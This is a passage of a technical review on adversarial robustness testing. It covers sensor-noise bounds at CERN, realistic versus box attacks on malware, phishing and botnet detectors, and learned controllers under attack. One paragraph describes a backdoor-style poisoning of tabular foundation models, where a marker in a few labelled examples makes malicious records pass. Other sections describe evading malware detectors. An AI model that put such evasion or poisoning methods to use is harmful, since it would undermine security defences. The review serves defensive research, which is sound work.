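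Discounting can also make the damage look small. A reward at step 100 counts 37% as much as one at the start, and a reward at step 500 counts less than 1% as much. With β = 40 on Hopper, one attack reduced SA-PPO's discounted return by 12% but its total reward by 63%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using average return instead.

Even a perfectly calibrated version of the method would not describe an attacker. It gives fragile policies narrow boxes and robust ones wide boxes (on Hopper, SA-PPO's were wider than the other policies' on nearly every channel), but an intruder doesn't have less access when the controller is fragile. The widths are more useful for diagnosis. If a controller tolerates an error of only 2 mm from a level sensor accurate to 5 mm, the engineer knows which instrument or which part of the controller to improve.

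### Measured noise at CERN

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* bases its limits on the sensors. The study comes from CERN, where bent crystals steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam and into an absorber. A crystal works only within a very small range of angles, so operators align it by rotating it while two monitors record radiation. When the crystal is aligned, radiation typically falls at the monitor near the crystal and rises sharply at the one near the absorber. A neural network helps the operators by classifying segments of the recording as aligned, partly aligned or not aligned.

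The monitors have two main kinds of noise. Electronic noise affects each one independently, while fluctuations in the beam affect both at once. The CERN team wrote the perturbation to channel c at time t as the sum of a shared part and an independent part:

δ(t, c) = 0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · v(t, c)

Here u and v can take any values between −1 and 1, and the result is in standard deviations of that channel within the window. The team chose 0.10 and 0.02 as cautious upper limits after analysing the noise in normal recordings.

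Each reading can move by up to 0.12, so a plain box with ε = 0.12 contains all these perturbations. It also contains many others, such as one monitor reading 0.12 too low while the other reads 0.12 too high, a difference of 0.24. Under the noise model, the difference can't exceed 0.04, because the shared part moves both readings the same way. At any one moment, the noise model permits only about 31% of the box.

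The excluded part matters for this classifier in particular because an aligned crystal usually produces a fall at one monitor and a rise at the other. The plain box lets an attack imitate or cancel that pattern much more strongly than ordinary noise could.

### Boxes around windows that no signal can produce

The network at CERN receives data z-scored per window, so a box around its input includes points that no raw signal could produce. The CERN team prove this for every such box, however small, provided the original readings are not all identical.

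If a single scaled value changes by less than ε and the rest stay the same, the new window is still inside the box. But its mean is no longer 0, so scaling a recording could not have produced it.

Three readings of the tank's level, 2, 3 and 4 m, show what happens to such an attack in practice.

| Stage | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled readings | −1.225 | 0 | 1.225 |
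| After an attack adds 0.1 to the third | −1.225 | 0 | 1.325 |
| After the pipeline scales the window again | −1.208 | −0.032 | 1.240 |

The third value ends up only about 0.016 above its original value, and the other two have also changed. If the model's mistake depended on the full 0.1 change, the model no longer makes it.

Padding causes a similar problem. The network expects 630 values per channel, and the pipeline fills shorter windows with zeros. An attack on the network's input can change those zeros, although they don't correspond to any measurement.

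### What the naive attack got wrong

To measure the effect, the CERN team ran PGD in several ways on 296 test windows, using two attack libraries, Foolbox and ART. The network classified 93.9% of these windows correctly without noise. The team defined robust accuracy as the share of windows whose predicted class the attack failed to change. They recorded the robust accuracy the software reported, then converted each successful attack back into a raw signal and checked whether it still changed the predicted class while respecting the padding and each channel's limits.

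| What the attack could change | Library | Reported | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal, with shared and independent noise | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Raw signal, with shared and independent noise | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| The same, but with each window's original mean and standard deviation kept fixed | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| The same, but with padding open to attack | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
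| Plain box, with padding protected and the window scaled again | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Plain box around the network's input | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

About three-quarters of the successes reported for the naive attack in the last row failed the check. A tester who trusted the software's figure would have concluded that small errors could change the classification of nine in ten windows, and would have rejected a network that is much more stable under realistic noise.

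A correct test has to include the scaling and padding during the search, as the CERN team did by adding both steps to the front of the network. Discarding impossible results afterwards is not enough. After that check, the two flawed ART attacks gave 86.8% and 91.9%, both above the 83.8% from the same library with the correct set-up, because they searched changes that could not occur and missed some that could.

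The two Foolbox results, 66.9% and 79.4%, give the best estimate of how much correlation matters. Both attacks accounted for the padding and scaling, and both could move each reading by up to 0.12. The main difference is that only the plain box let the two monitors err independently by the full amount, which probably explains most of the 12.5-percentage-point gap.

The team then continued training the network on PGD attacks that followed the noise model.

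| Network | No noise | Half the measured limits | Measured limits | Twice the measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 39.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 94.3% | 91.9% | 86.2% | 57.8% |

Robust accuracy rose by 4.7, 6.8 and 18.6 percentage points. The gain without noise was one window out of 296, so the safest conclusion is that the training did no harm. The original network's result fell by half when the noise doubled, so an error in measuring the noise could completely change the assessment.

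When windows overlap, each raw reading also appears in many successive windows, and its error must be the same in all of them. The CERN team found one perturbation of a full scan that met this constraint and changed a run of neighbouring windows from aligned to partly aligned. An operator might then miss the right angle and have to repeat the scan. The demonstration used a single recording, so it doesn't show how common such runs are.

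Including the scaling makes robustness harder to certify, because computing a window's standard deviation involves squares, a square root and a division, which many verification tools can't handle without extra work. The CERN team therefore relied on attacks, so their figures may overestimate the network's robustness.

### Earlier work on unequal widths

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a single ε makes sense for pixels, which share a scale, but not for a mixture of positions, angles and joint torques with different measurement errors. It gives each input its own ε instead. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that a single bound can make a controller needlessly cautious, because some inputs may be known exactly.

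The mathematics barely changes. For a linear model with weights w, the worst-case shift in the output was ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With separate widths it becomes

ε₁|w₁| + … + εₙ|wₙ|

After min–max scaling, a tester interested in sensor error could use widths of 0.001 for the water tank's level, 0.005 for its inflow and 0 for its pump.

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, went further and allowed for correlation. They worked on malware, credit applications and spam, where features depend on one another (an applicant's age and number of dependants, for example). Their constraint multiplies the perturbation by a matrix Ω before measuring it:

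‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

If Ω is diagonal, each feature gets its own limit. Erdemir and colleagues also derived Ω from the covariance of the data, which turns the L2 norm into the Mahalanobis distance. This distance is larger for changes that go against the usual correlations than for changes that follow them.

Suppose the tank has two level sensors with a correlation of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 40 cm each. A Mahalanobis limit of 0.1 lets both readings rise together by 4 cm. If one rises while the other falls by the same amount, each can move only about 3 mm.

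Erdemir and colleagues trained detectors with uniform and non-uniform limits on perturbations, keeping the average perturbation size equal. They tested the detectors on malicious PDF files that an attack program had rewritten to evade detection. An ordinary detector caught 11.1% of these files, one trained with uniform perturbations caught 87.4%, and one trained with non-uniform perturbations based on the covariance of harmless files caught 92.9%. The last two were almost equally accurate on unaltered files (97.6% and 97.8%). The gain is modest but useful, because the attack changed real files and did not follow either training constraint.

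Most of the improvement in their certification results comes from changing the set of perturbations, not the detector. For a spam detector trained with uniform perturbations, the share of spam accounts with a certificate rose from 34.7% under a uniform limit to 80.2% under a Mahalanobis limit. The detector trained with non-uniform perturbations reached 43.0% under the same uniform limit and 81.3% under the Mahalanobis limit, the latter only about one percentage point more than the other detector.

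### Still a box after rescaling

Defenders of the infinity-norm bound can meet the demand for separate widths by rescaling the data. If channel i may change by up to rᵢ, dividing that channel by rᵢ means every channel may change by up to 1. The set of allowed changes is then an ordinary box again, and the usual attacks and proofs work without modification. Chen and colleagues in effect confirmed this when they adapted four existing attacks to their method just by replacing ε with rᵢ.

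A single ε can be applied to every channel once the data are scaled, but its meaning depends on the scaling. Engineers choose min–max scaling or z-scoring to help a network learn, which does not ensure that equal scaled changes are equally plausible or equally harmful across channels. The threat model therefore has to include a judgment about how far each channel could really move.

Researchers don't agree on how to set a separate width for each channel's bound. The CERN team derive the widths from noise. Chen and colleagues make them smaller where the policy is sensitive, to keep the damage within a tolerance. In some of their tests, Erdemir and colleagues instead made the widths larger for features with more influence on the answer, so that training would protect the detector where it was most exposed. A reader who sees only the widths can't tell whether they describe the instruments, the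 model or an attacker.

Fixed rescaling also can't reproduce widths that change with the state. The tester would have to rescale the channels at every step, as Chen and colleagues' method in effect does.

A box cannot represent correlation between errors in different channels, which is the larger problem. Whatever its widths, a box that allows both of the tank's level sensors to read 4 cm too high must also allow one to read 4 cm too high and the other 4 cm too low.

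Defenders can still use a box if they bound the causes of the errors instead of the readings. The CERN team did this with three variables at each moment, one for the noise shared by the two monitors and one for each monitor's own noise. Each variable stays between −1 and 1, and a formula turns the three into two readings. Standard PGD software can then search an ordinary box while the readings remain correlated. But defenders need to know how the errors arise, which requires much more information than choosing a value of ε.

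Engineers can learn from recordings how noise in different sensors is related, but an intruder needn't follow the same pattern. Someone who controls only one of the tank's level sensors can move that reading by a metre but can't move the other. The Mahalanobis limit in the earlier example would allow a change of less than 6 mm to one sensor alone, so it would exclude nearly everything this intruder could do. If the intruder controls both sensors and has to get past an alarm that compares them, the normal correlation becomes a good model of the attack. A tester therefore needs to know which channels the intruder controls before deciding how to relate the channels' errors.

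## Whether robustness inside the box carries over to realistic manipulation

Even a tester who considers the box unrealistic may want to train against it, because realistic attacks are slow to compute. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that PGD took about 0.002 seconds to alter one malware record, while an attack that rewrites a malicious program and checks that it still works took about 45 seconds. If training on PGD examples also protected a model against realistic attacks, the box's lack of realism would matter much less.

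Researchers have directly tested whether this kind of robustness carries over to realistic manipulation of text, network traffic, malicious files, and financial and medical records. In the tests on numerical data, they measured perturbations with the L2 norm, so the results are more about small, unconstrained changes in general than about the infinity-norm box.

### Text, botnets and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained models on examples from an unrealistic attack and then tested them against a realistic one. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of examples from the realistic attack.

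In the text tasks, the unrealistic attack misspells words ("pKorly" for "poorly") and the realistic one, TextFooler, substitutes synonyms. For botnets, which are networks of infected computers, the unrealistic attack is PGD and the realistic one is FENCE, a gradient attack that keeps related traffic features consistent. For Windows malware, the unrealistic attack is also PGD and the realistic one is AIMED, which modifies the program file and runs it in isolation to check that it still works. The table shows each model's accuracy under the realistic attack.

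| Task | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Rbot) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on PGD examples stopped every FENCE attack in the botnet test, even though none of those examples obeyed the rules for valid traffic. Both attacks had the same L2 limit, so PGD could make every change FENCE could. A model that resisted all changes within that limit would therefore also resist FENCE.

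AIMED had no such limit. To compare distances, Dyrmishi and colleagues divided how far an attack moved a record by the distance to the nearest correctly classified record of the class the attacker wanted. On malware, this ratio averaged 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED, so AIMED moved records roughly two thousand times as far. It also moved them in a different direction from PGD. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, was 0.39 for malware but between 0.88 and 0.97 for the botnets.

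The text results fit this explanation less well. The two text attacks had similar directions (0.89 and 0.92 on the two data sets measured) and distances, but hardening on misspellings gave at most half the benefit of hardening on synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the gap to the synonym attack producing more varied examples. The botnet detectors may have been unusually easy to protect. In the Neris data, both attacks mainly exploited one feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training against either repaired the same weakness.

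PGD's need for gradients doesn't seem to explain the malware result. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so PGD had to compute its examples on a separate neural network. But MoEvA2, a genetic search that needs no gradients, did no better. Training on its examples left accuracy at 75.8%, even though all of them satisfied the known rules for malware features. Accuracy also stayed the same when the number of unrealistic examples rose from 1,500 to 6,000.

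### Malicious PDF files

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test on four detectors of malicious PDF files. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, use a file's structure, recording which kinds of object it contains. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata. The realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious file, and checks that the result still does harm.

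The unrealistic attack changes the detector's input features directly. Starting from a malicious file's features x_M, it looks for features x that minimise

f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖₂²

Here f is the detector's maliciousness score, and λ sets the penalty for each change. Tong and colleagues repeatedly ran this attack, added the results to the training data and retrained the detector. They then measured how many of 100 malicious files the detector still caught after EvadeML altered them.

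| Detector | Original | Trained on feature changes | Same, with essential features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes/no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on feature changes was completely effective for PDFRate but left SL2013 and Hidost with serious gaps. Tong and colleagues closed most of these gaps by preventing the unrealistic attack used in training from altering a few features that a malicious file needs to work, such as the path to its embedded code. These were only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 of Hidost's 961.

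Detectors trained on EvadeML did badly against other attacks. The MalGAN attack evaded most of them every time, while detectors trained on feature changes, with the essential features fixed, caught all of its files. Another attack disguised keywords in the file by writing them in hexadecimal. The numerical version of PDFRate caught about 30% of these files after training on EvadeML and 100% after training on feature changes. Training on a broad mathematical threat model can therefore give wider protection than training on one realistic attack, which supports the case for the box as a general test.

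But Tong and colleagues used the squared L2 norm instead of a box. Three of their four detectors have only yes/no features, for which this norm counts how many features change. A box can't limit that number, because it allows no valid change if ε is below 1 and lets every feature change at once if ε is 1. Retraining also made the structural detectors miss more malicious files when the limit on false alarms was very low, which matters to an operator who can investigate only a few alarms a day.

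### What makes a record valid

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the rules for tabular data into four kinds: which features an attacker can change, each feature's minimum and maximum values, its type (a whole number or a category, for example) and its relations to other features. The system computes some features from others, so an attacker who changes one value may unknowingly change several. A monitoring system that finds a broken rule can reject the record before the model's output has any effect.

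An invented network traffic record illustrates what happens when software repairs an invalid attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the relation in the record's last row as an example from botnet data.

| Feature | Rule | Original | After PGD | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses TCP | Attacker can't change it | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Connections | Whole number | 10 | 10.6 | 11 |
| Bytes sent | Free | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
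| Bytes per connection | Bytes sent ÷ connections | 100 | 92 | 100 |

The repair returns the last feature to its original value. If the detector missed the altered record because 92 bytes per connection looked harmless, it will probably catch the repaired one.

In Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, the attack makes such repairs during the search, so that each step starts from a more nearly valid record. It also subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the loss it is trying to increase. In loan data, for example, an applicant's open accounts can't outnumber their total accounts, and the penalty is

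max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A record with 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2, and any valid record has a penalty of 0.

### How much the rules weaken an attack

Sheatsley and colleagues found that many standard adversarial examples broke rules learned from the data. They moved numerical features by 0.01 per step for up to 35 steps, which is an infinity-norm bound of 0.35. After more than ten steps, when PGD could have moved a feature by more than 0.1, at least 60% of its examples were invalid in both the network and the phishing data.

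Sheatsley and colleagues repaired examples after the attack finished, using a logic solver that could change up to a fifth of the features. The solver failed on about 40% of the phishing examples, and they counted every failure as a correct classification. Part of the gain they report from enforcing the rules therefore comes from examples this solver couldn't repair but a better one might have.

They also wrote an attack that changes one influential feature at a time. At ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. PGD breaks the rules more often because it changes every feature at once, as attacks in an infinity-norm box usually do. An attacker who knows this can easily avoid most violations by changing one feature at a time.

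About 1.7% of the genuine network records in the test set broke the learned rules, so a system that rejected every violation would also reject some genuine traffic.

Simonetto and colleagues give stronger evidence that rules can make a model look safer than it is. One of their phishing detectors classified 93.6% of phishing addresses correctly. An earlier gradient attack that respected the rules reduced this only to 91.9%, but their improved version reduced it to 10.9% under the same rules and L2 limit of 0.5.

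The botnet data has 360 relations between features, and even the improved gradient attack failed against all five models on it. Adding a genetic search reduced one model's accuracy to zero and another's to 40.8%, while the other three stayed at 94% or above. When the search was extended to 1,000 rounds, the model at 40.8% and one of those three also fell to zero, and the remaining two withstood every attack. Enforcing such relations therefore removes many attacks, but a tester who measures the benefit with a short search will overstate it.

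### Ordinary PGD training against valid attacks

Simonetto and colleagues also trained their models with ordinary PGD and then attacked them with only valid records. Each cell gives a model's accuracy under attack before and after this training.

| Data | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 8.9% → 56.7% | 10.8% → 56.2% | 49.5% → 69.8% | 58.0% → 90.0% |
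| Loan applications | 7.9% → 70.3% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 53.6% → 12.1% |
| Botnet traffic | 95.3% → 95.3% | 94.0% → 97.1% | 40.8% → 94.0% | 95.3% → 95.1% |
| Intensive-care patients | 45.9% → 65.1% | 60.9% → 66.6% | 50.3% → 52.1% | 63.8% → 45.2% |

Accuracy under attack rose by more than 15 percentage points in 8 of the 16 combinations. Three of the others had little room to improve because their accuracy was already 94% or more. On loan applications, training added 63 points for RLN and only 8 for VIME, so whether protection carries over depends on the model as well as the type of data.

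STG became worse on loans mainly because PGD training lowered its accuracy on unaltered applications from 66.4% to 15.6%. The results for a fifth model, TabNet, are hard to interpret. After training, it was correct on 99.5% of unaltered phishing addresses but on none of the unaltered loan applications. Simonetto and colleagues tested only one class in each data set (phishing addresses and rejected loans, for instance), so a model that gave every record the same label would score either 100% or 0%.

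Valid records within an L2 limit are a subset of all the points within it. If PGD training had made a model robust at every point, no valid attack within the limit could have succeeded. VIME's poor result on loans therefore shows that PGD training did not make it robust within this limit, which is a different problem from an attacker exceeding the limit.

### Box attacks on security data in 2026

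Recent work on security data still uses plain boxes. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested detectors of phishing and malicious network traffic on four data sets, with bounds of up to 0.30 standard deviations. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, was correct on 98.1% of unaltered phishing data. Its accuracy, averaged over all bounds from 0 to 0.30, was 98.0% under an attack that estimates gradients and 36.2% under one that searches at random. Small changes to the input rarely alter a decision tree's output, so the first attack had almost no gradient to follow, and a tester who used only that attack would have declared the model robust.

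Rajhans and Khawarev's attacks don't enforce rules about valid records. They consider this more reasonable for phishing, where the attacker builds the page, than for network traffic, where some features are fixed functions of others. But they describe the phishing features as having only two or three values each, and, as with the tank's pump channel, a change of 0.30 standard deviations can't turn one valid value into another. In one of the network data sets, they coded the protocol as a number, which lets an attack move a connection partway from one protocol to another.

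Their figures include invalid records, which makes them too pessimistic when the attacker has to send valid traffic within the same bound. The attacks' small search budgets may have made the figures too optimistic.

Rajhans and Khawarev also retrained their tree-based models on examples from the random search. XGBoost's average on phishing data rose from 37.2% to 75.5% against the same attack. They tested the retrained models against three attacks, all inside the same box. The gain is therefore evidence of better robustness within the box, but it doesn't show how the models would handle a rewritten web page.

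Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) are more careful about what a box attack can show in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. A tabular foundation model learns from a large collection of tables and then classifies new records by comparing them with labelled examples supplied at the time of use. Nassiri and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, along with XGBoost, on two network traffic datasets. They used bounds from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations and let the attack alter every feature.

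Each attack was compared with random noise of the same size. On one data set at ε = 0.50, TabICL's error rate was only 0.6 percentage points higher under attack than under noise, so the attack's success rate there was high mostly because almost any disturbance of that size would cause errors. TabPFN-2.5's gap on the same data was 38 points at ε = 0.20. On the other data set, the largest gap for each of the three models was more than 50 points.

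Nassiri and colleagues describe these results as "model-space vulnerability" and say the results don't show that real traffic could produce the altered records. For example, the variance of packet length is always the square of its standard deviation, and an attack that changes each column freely would break that relation almost every time. Their data originally included both columns, which they removed for other reasons.

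They also tried attacks on the labelled examples rather than on the record being classified. Placing a marker in 10 of the 2,000 examples, with a false label of "harmless", made TabPFN-2.5 accept 96% of malicious records that carried the same marker. The marker set a few features to 10 standard deviations, far outside any box in use. But when the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records to supply, accuracy did not fall systematically. The attacks' success depended more on how much the attacker could fabricate than on how many records they controlled.

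### What carries over to sensors

Work on sensor data has mostly tested hardened models against more gradient attacks. In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for false data inside a car. They replaced one second of readings in a ten-second recording with random values from each signal's normal range, then used gradient attacks to hide the change from the detector. Training the detector on FGSM examples also protected it against three other gradient attacks, and it was right about 99% of the time against all four. But a replayed or slowly drifting signal could be much harder to detect, because it lacks the sudden jumps that random values create.

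In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues tested attacks with bounds from 0.01 to 0.91 on detectors for vehicle-charging stations and for a room with temperature, humidity and gas sensors. With no attack, one charging-station detector caught 92.1% of anomalies. It caught 83.5% at ε = 0.11 and 68.5% at ε = 0.31. They kept categories fixed and every value within its valid range, which is more realistic than an unrestricted box but still allows a charging fee that doesn't match the energy delivered. They also say that changes above 0.3 are usually not considered stealthy because the human eye can perceive them, a reason that comes from image research.

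Dyrmishi, Tong, Simonetto and their colleagues tested transfer directly, but not on plant sensors. The claim that box training protects a water tank against replay, drift or a captured sensor is therefore an inference from other kinds of data, and there are reasons to doubt it.

For a linear model, it is possible to calculate exactly how far a guarantee inside the box extends beyond it. If no change within ε can alter a decision, the score must be more than ε‖w‖₁ from the threshold. An intruder who can change a set S of inputs by up to r each can shift the score by at most r times the sum of their absolute weights. The guarantee covers this intruder if

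r × (sum of |wᵢ| over S) ≤ ε‖w‖₁

For the guarantee to apply, the intruder's inputs can carry at most a share ε/r of the total weight. With ε = 0.1 and changes across the full range (r = 1), the limit is 10%. If a tank model puts 80% of its weight on the level readings, the guarantee covers level errors of up to 0.125 of the range, or about 62 cm. With 20% of the weight there, it covers errors of up to 2.5 m.

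Protection against a captured sensor therefore depends on how widely the model spreads its weight across sensors, and box training doesn't favor spreading it. Suppose the tank has two level sensors. One model puts a weight of 1 on the first sensor, and another puts 0.5 on each. The worst case inside the box is ε for both, but an intruder who controls the first sensor has twice as much influence over the first model as over the second. Deep networks can fail in a similar way, as Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network did when only four pixels changed.

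The direction of an attack matters too, as the malware results suggest. Suppose FGSM changes all 180 values in an hour of tank data, while an intruder lowers only the 60 level readings by a constant amount. If FGSM also lowers all 60, the cosine similarity between the two changes is 60/√(60 × 180), or about 0.58. If FGSM instead lowers 30 and raises the other 30, the similarity is zero. Box training is more likely to help with a constant offset if the model relies on the average level, because the gradient then has the same sign for all 60 readings. A model that relies on minute-to-minute changes will be trained mostly on alternating errors.

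Tong and colleagues also altered only malicious files, so their detectors learned to keep flagging them. Training a tank detector on altered versions of normal data is meant to teach it not to flag them, which could make it slower to notice a drift.

Testers have less practical reason to rely on transfer for sensors than for malware. AIMED needs an isolated computer and about 45 seconds to make one malware example, but software can add a ramp to a recorded tank level, or replace it with last week's values, almost instantly. Finding the most damaging version that doesn't set off an alarm takes longer, but a tester who has trained a tank detector inside the box can still run it on replayed, drifting and delayed readings the same day.

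## Whether a changed decision becomes a changed outcome

Counting changed outputs is a fair way to test a detector, because a missed alarm is itself a failure. A controller's output, however, is only one step in a longer process. The operator of a water tank cares whether the tank overflows, and starting a pump a minute early may not affect that.

Gradient attacks on controllers search for changed actions. FGSM needs a correct answer to compute a loss, but nobody has labelled the best action for every state. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned controllers, describes the usual workaround, which is to treat the controller's preferred action as the correct one. The attack then moves each reading in the direction that makes this action less likely. The calculation does not include the consequences of the replacement action.

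### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a vehicle loses its satellite signal and has to estimate its position by dead reckoning, which means adding up its measured velocity over time. If the velocity channel has a standard deviation of 2 m/s, ε = 0.1 after z-scoring allows an error of up to 0.2 m/s in each reading. An attacker who adds 0.2 m/s to every reading for 300 seconds shifts the estimated position by 0.2 × 300 = 60 m. If the attacker instead flips the sign of the error at every one-second reading, the position error alternates between 0.2 m and zero.

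| Pattern of velocity errors | Infinity norm | L2 norm | Position error within 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +0.2 m/s | 0.1 | 1.73 | 60 m |
| Random sign each second | 0.1 | 1.73 | Typically 3.5 m at the end |
| Alternating sign | 0.1 | 1.73 | At most 0.2 m |

Switching to a different norm wouldn't help, because L0, L1, L2 and the infinity norm all ignore signs.

The impulse response of dead reckoning is 1, 1, 1 and so on, so the sum of its absolute values grows without limit. The position error can therefore also grow without limit as the vehicle keeps driving, however small the velocity error is.

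Feedback changes this. Suppose the satellite signal returns, the attacker can't alter it, and each second the vehicle uses it to remove a tenth of its position error. Under the constant attack, the error e then follows

eₜ₊₁ = 0.9eₜ + 0.2

The error levels off at 2 m, where the correction of 0.2 m each second cancels the new error. The impulse response is now 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, so the limit is 10 × 0.2 = 2 m.

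Control engineers call a system input-to-state stable if a bounded disturbance can push it only a bounded distance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, uses this property for controllers whose models come from limited data and therefore always contain some error. In its standard form, the condition is

‖xₖ − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − x̄‖, k) + γ(largest disturbance)

Here x̄ is the state where the system would normally settle. The β term is the effect of the starting point and shrinks to zero over time, while the γ term depends only on the size of the disturbance. For the corrected vehicle, β is the initial error times 0.9ᵏ and γ is ten times the velocity error. Dead reckoning alone has no valid γ. A system with this property can still be unsafe, because a bounded error can be too large.

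The water tank can behave in either way at the same ε. If a controller keeps the level reading at 3 m and an attacker makes that reading 0.5 m too low (ε = 0.1 with min–max scaling), the true level settles at 3.5 m. Another controller might run the pump just long enough to remove the reported inflow. An inflow reading that is 10 m³/h too low, also ε = 0.1, then leaves an extra 10 m³ in the tank every hour, which raises the level by 20 cm. A tank that starts at 3 m is full after ten hours. A test covering only the first minute would show a small change in pumping in both cases.

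### Three learned controllers under attack

Khilji and colleagues measured decisions and outcomes separately for three learned controllers. DeepRM assigns a computing cluster's resources to jobs. Decima schedules data-processing jobs whose stages depend on one another. Rossi, which they named after the first author of the paper that introduced it, sets the number and size of a service's containers.

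Before the tests, nine predictions were recorded that a learned controller would do worse than a conventional comparator under some disturbance. Three concerned small adversarial changes to the learned controller's input, with ε = 0.05. The attack on DeepRM and Decima was FGSM. Rossi sorts its readings into a few ranges and looks up the action in a table, so the attack on it moved readings into a neighbouring range instead. Each comparator came with the controller's published code.

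| Controller | Effect of the attack on decisions | Lead over comparator, no attack | Lead under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | Preferred action changed in 69.8% of states | 24.5 (mean slowdown) | 23.6 |
| Decima | Probability of the target action fell from 0.341 to 0.279 | 3.0% (mean completion time) | 2,001 time units |
| Rossi | Action changed on 20.9% of steps | −85.8 (cost) | −91.0 |

Slowdown is the time a job spends in the system divided by the time it needs to run. Without the attack, mean slowdown was 36.5 for DeepRM and 61.0 for its comparator. The comparator read the true state throughout, so the attack did not affect its slowdown. The attack changed more than two-thirds of DeepRM's preferred actions, but the drop in DeepRM's lead implies that its mean slowdown rose to only about 37.4.

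Decima also kept its lead. Rossi already had a higher cost than its comparator before the attack, which added about 5 cost units. The paper's text counts the adversarial prediction as failed for all three controllers, but its results table marks Rossi's as confirmed because the gap widened. Either way, no controller that led its comparator before the attack fell behind it afterward.

When Khilji and colleagues raised ε to 0.2, the DeepRM run never finished. They report this but exclude the run from the comparison because they considered 0.2 unrealistically high. Other researchers routinely use bounds of this size, and a scheduler that never completes its jobs may be the worst outcome in the study. But a quirk of the simulator could also explain a single unfinished run.

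Nobody has explained why so many changed decisions did so little harm at ε = 0.05. One possible explanation is that a scheduler often has several nearly equivalent actions, so replacing one with another has little effect. Khilji and colleagues tested this by training versions of DeepRM with fewer visible actions. Cutting the actions from ten to three should have made each wrong choice more harmful, but they detected no increase in damage. With only one visible action, the controller failed to learn the task, so that version couldn't test the explanation.

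Feedback is another possible explanation, since a scheduler receives the queue again at the next step and can often start the job it passed over. The attack may also have been too weak, because FGSM perturbs the input to change the action, whether or not the new action worsens the outcome.

### What a ten-second delay did to the comparison

Khilji and colleagues also delayed the telemetry, this time for both the learned controllers and their comparators. Rossi, which had been losing to its comparator, beat it by 965 cost units when the readings were ten seconds old. This looks like strong evidence that the learned autoscaler copes well with old data.

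The comparator was a simple threshold rule with no safeguard against overreacting. Under the delay, it swung repeatedly between the minimum and maximum number of containers, and the load at times reached about three times the service's capacity. Khilji and colleagues therefore wrote a second comparator that follows the specification of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running online services. This comparator ignores deviations of less than 10% and waits 300 seconds before scaling down.

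| Condition | Rossi's lead over the threshold rule | Rossi's lead over the production-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, accurate readings | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Readings 10 seconds old | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Altered readings, ε = 0.05 | −91.0 | −36.8 |

Nearly all of the apparent advantage came from the threshold rule's collapse. Across eight settings of the production-style controller, Rossi's lead under delay was never more than 62, and in several settings Rossi lost.

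The threshold rule cost less than the other comparator when readings were fresh, so a tester who chose the strongest comparator under normal conditions would have picked the one that failed under delay. The learned controller's lead can grow under a disturbance because it handles the disturbance well or because the comparator handles it badly. To tell which, a tester has to report each controller's result with and without the disturbance, and include a controller that operators would actually run.

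The other two controllers had similar problems. DeepRM's lead under delay grew to 195.7, but its comparator did nothing in 68.6% of the steps because of how the test handled outdated decisions. Handling them differently cut the lead by 63%. Decima beat its comparator by a wide margin at the main delay setting but lost to it at a quarter of that delay.

Even a comparator that seems stronger may perform worse. Khilji and colleagues also compared Decima with a second scheduler, which takes the dependencies between job stages into account and which they describe as stronger than the first. Under the adversarial attack, Decima's lead over this scheduler was about 150,000 time units, compared with 2,001 over the original one. If Decima performed about equally in both tests, the second scheduler was much slower than the first.

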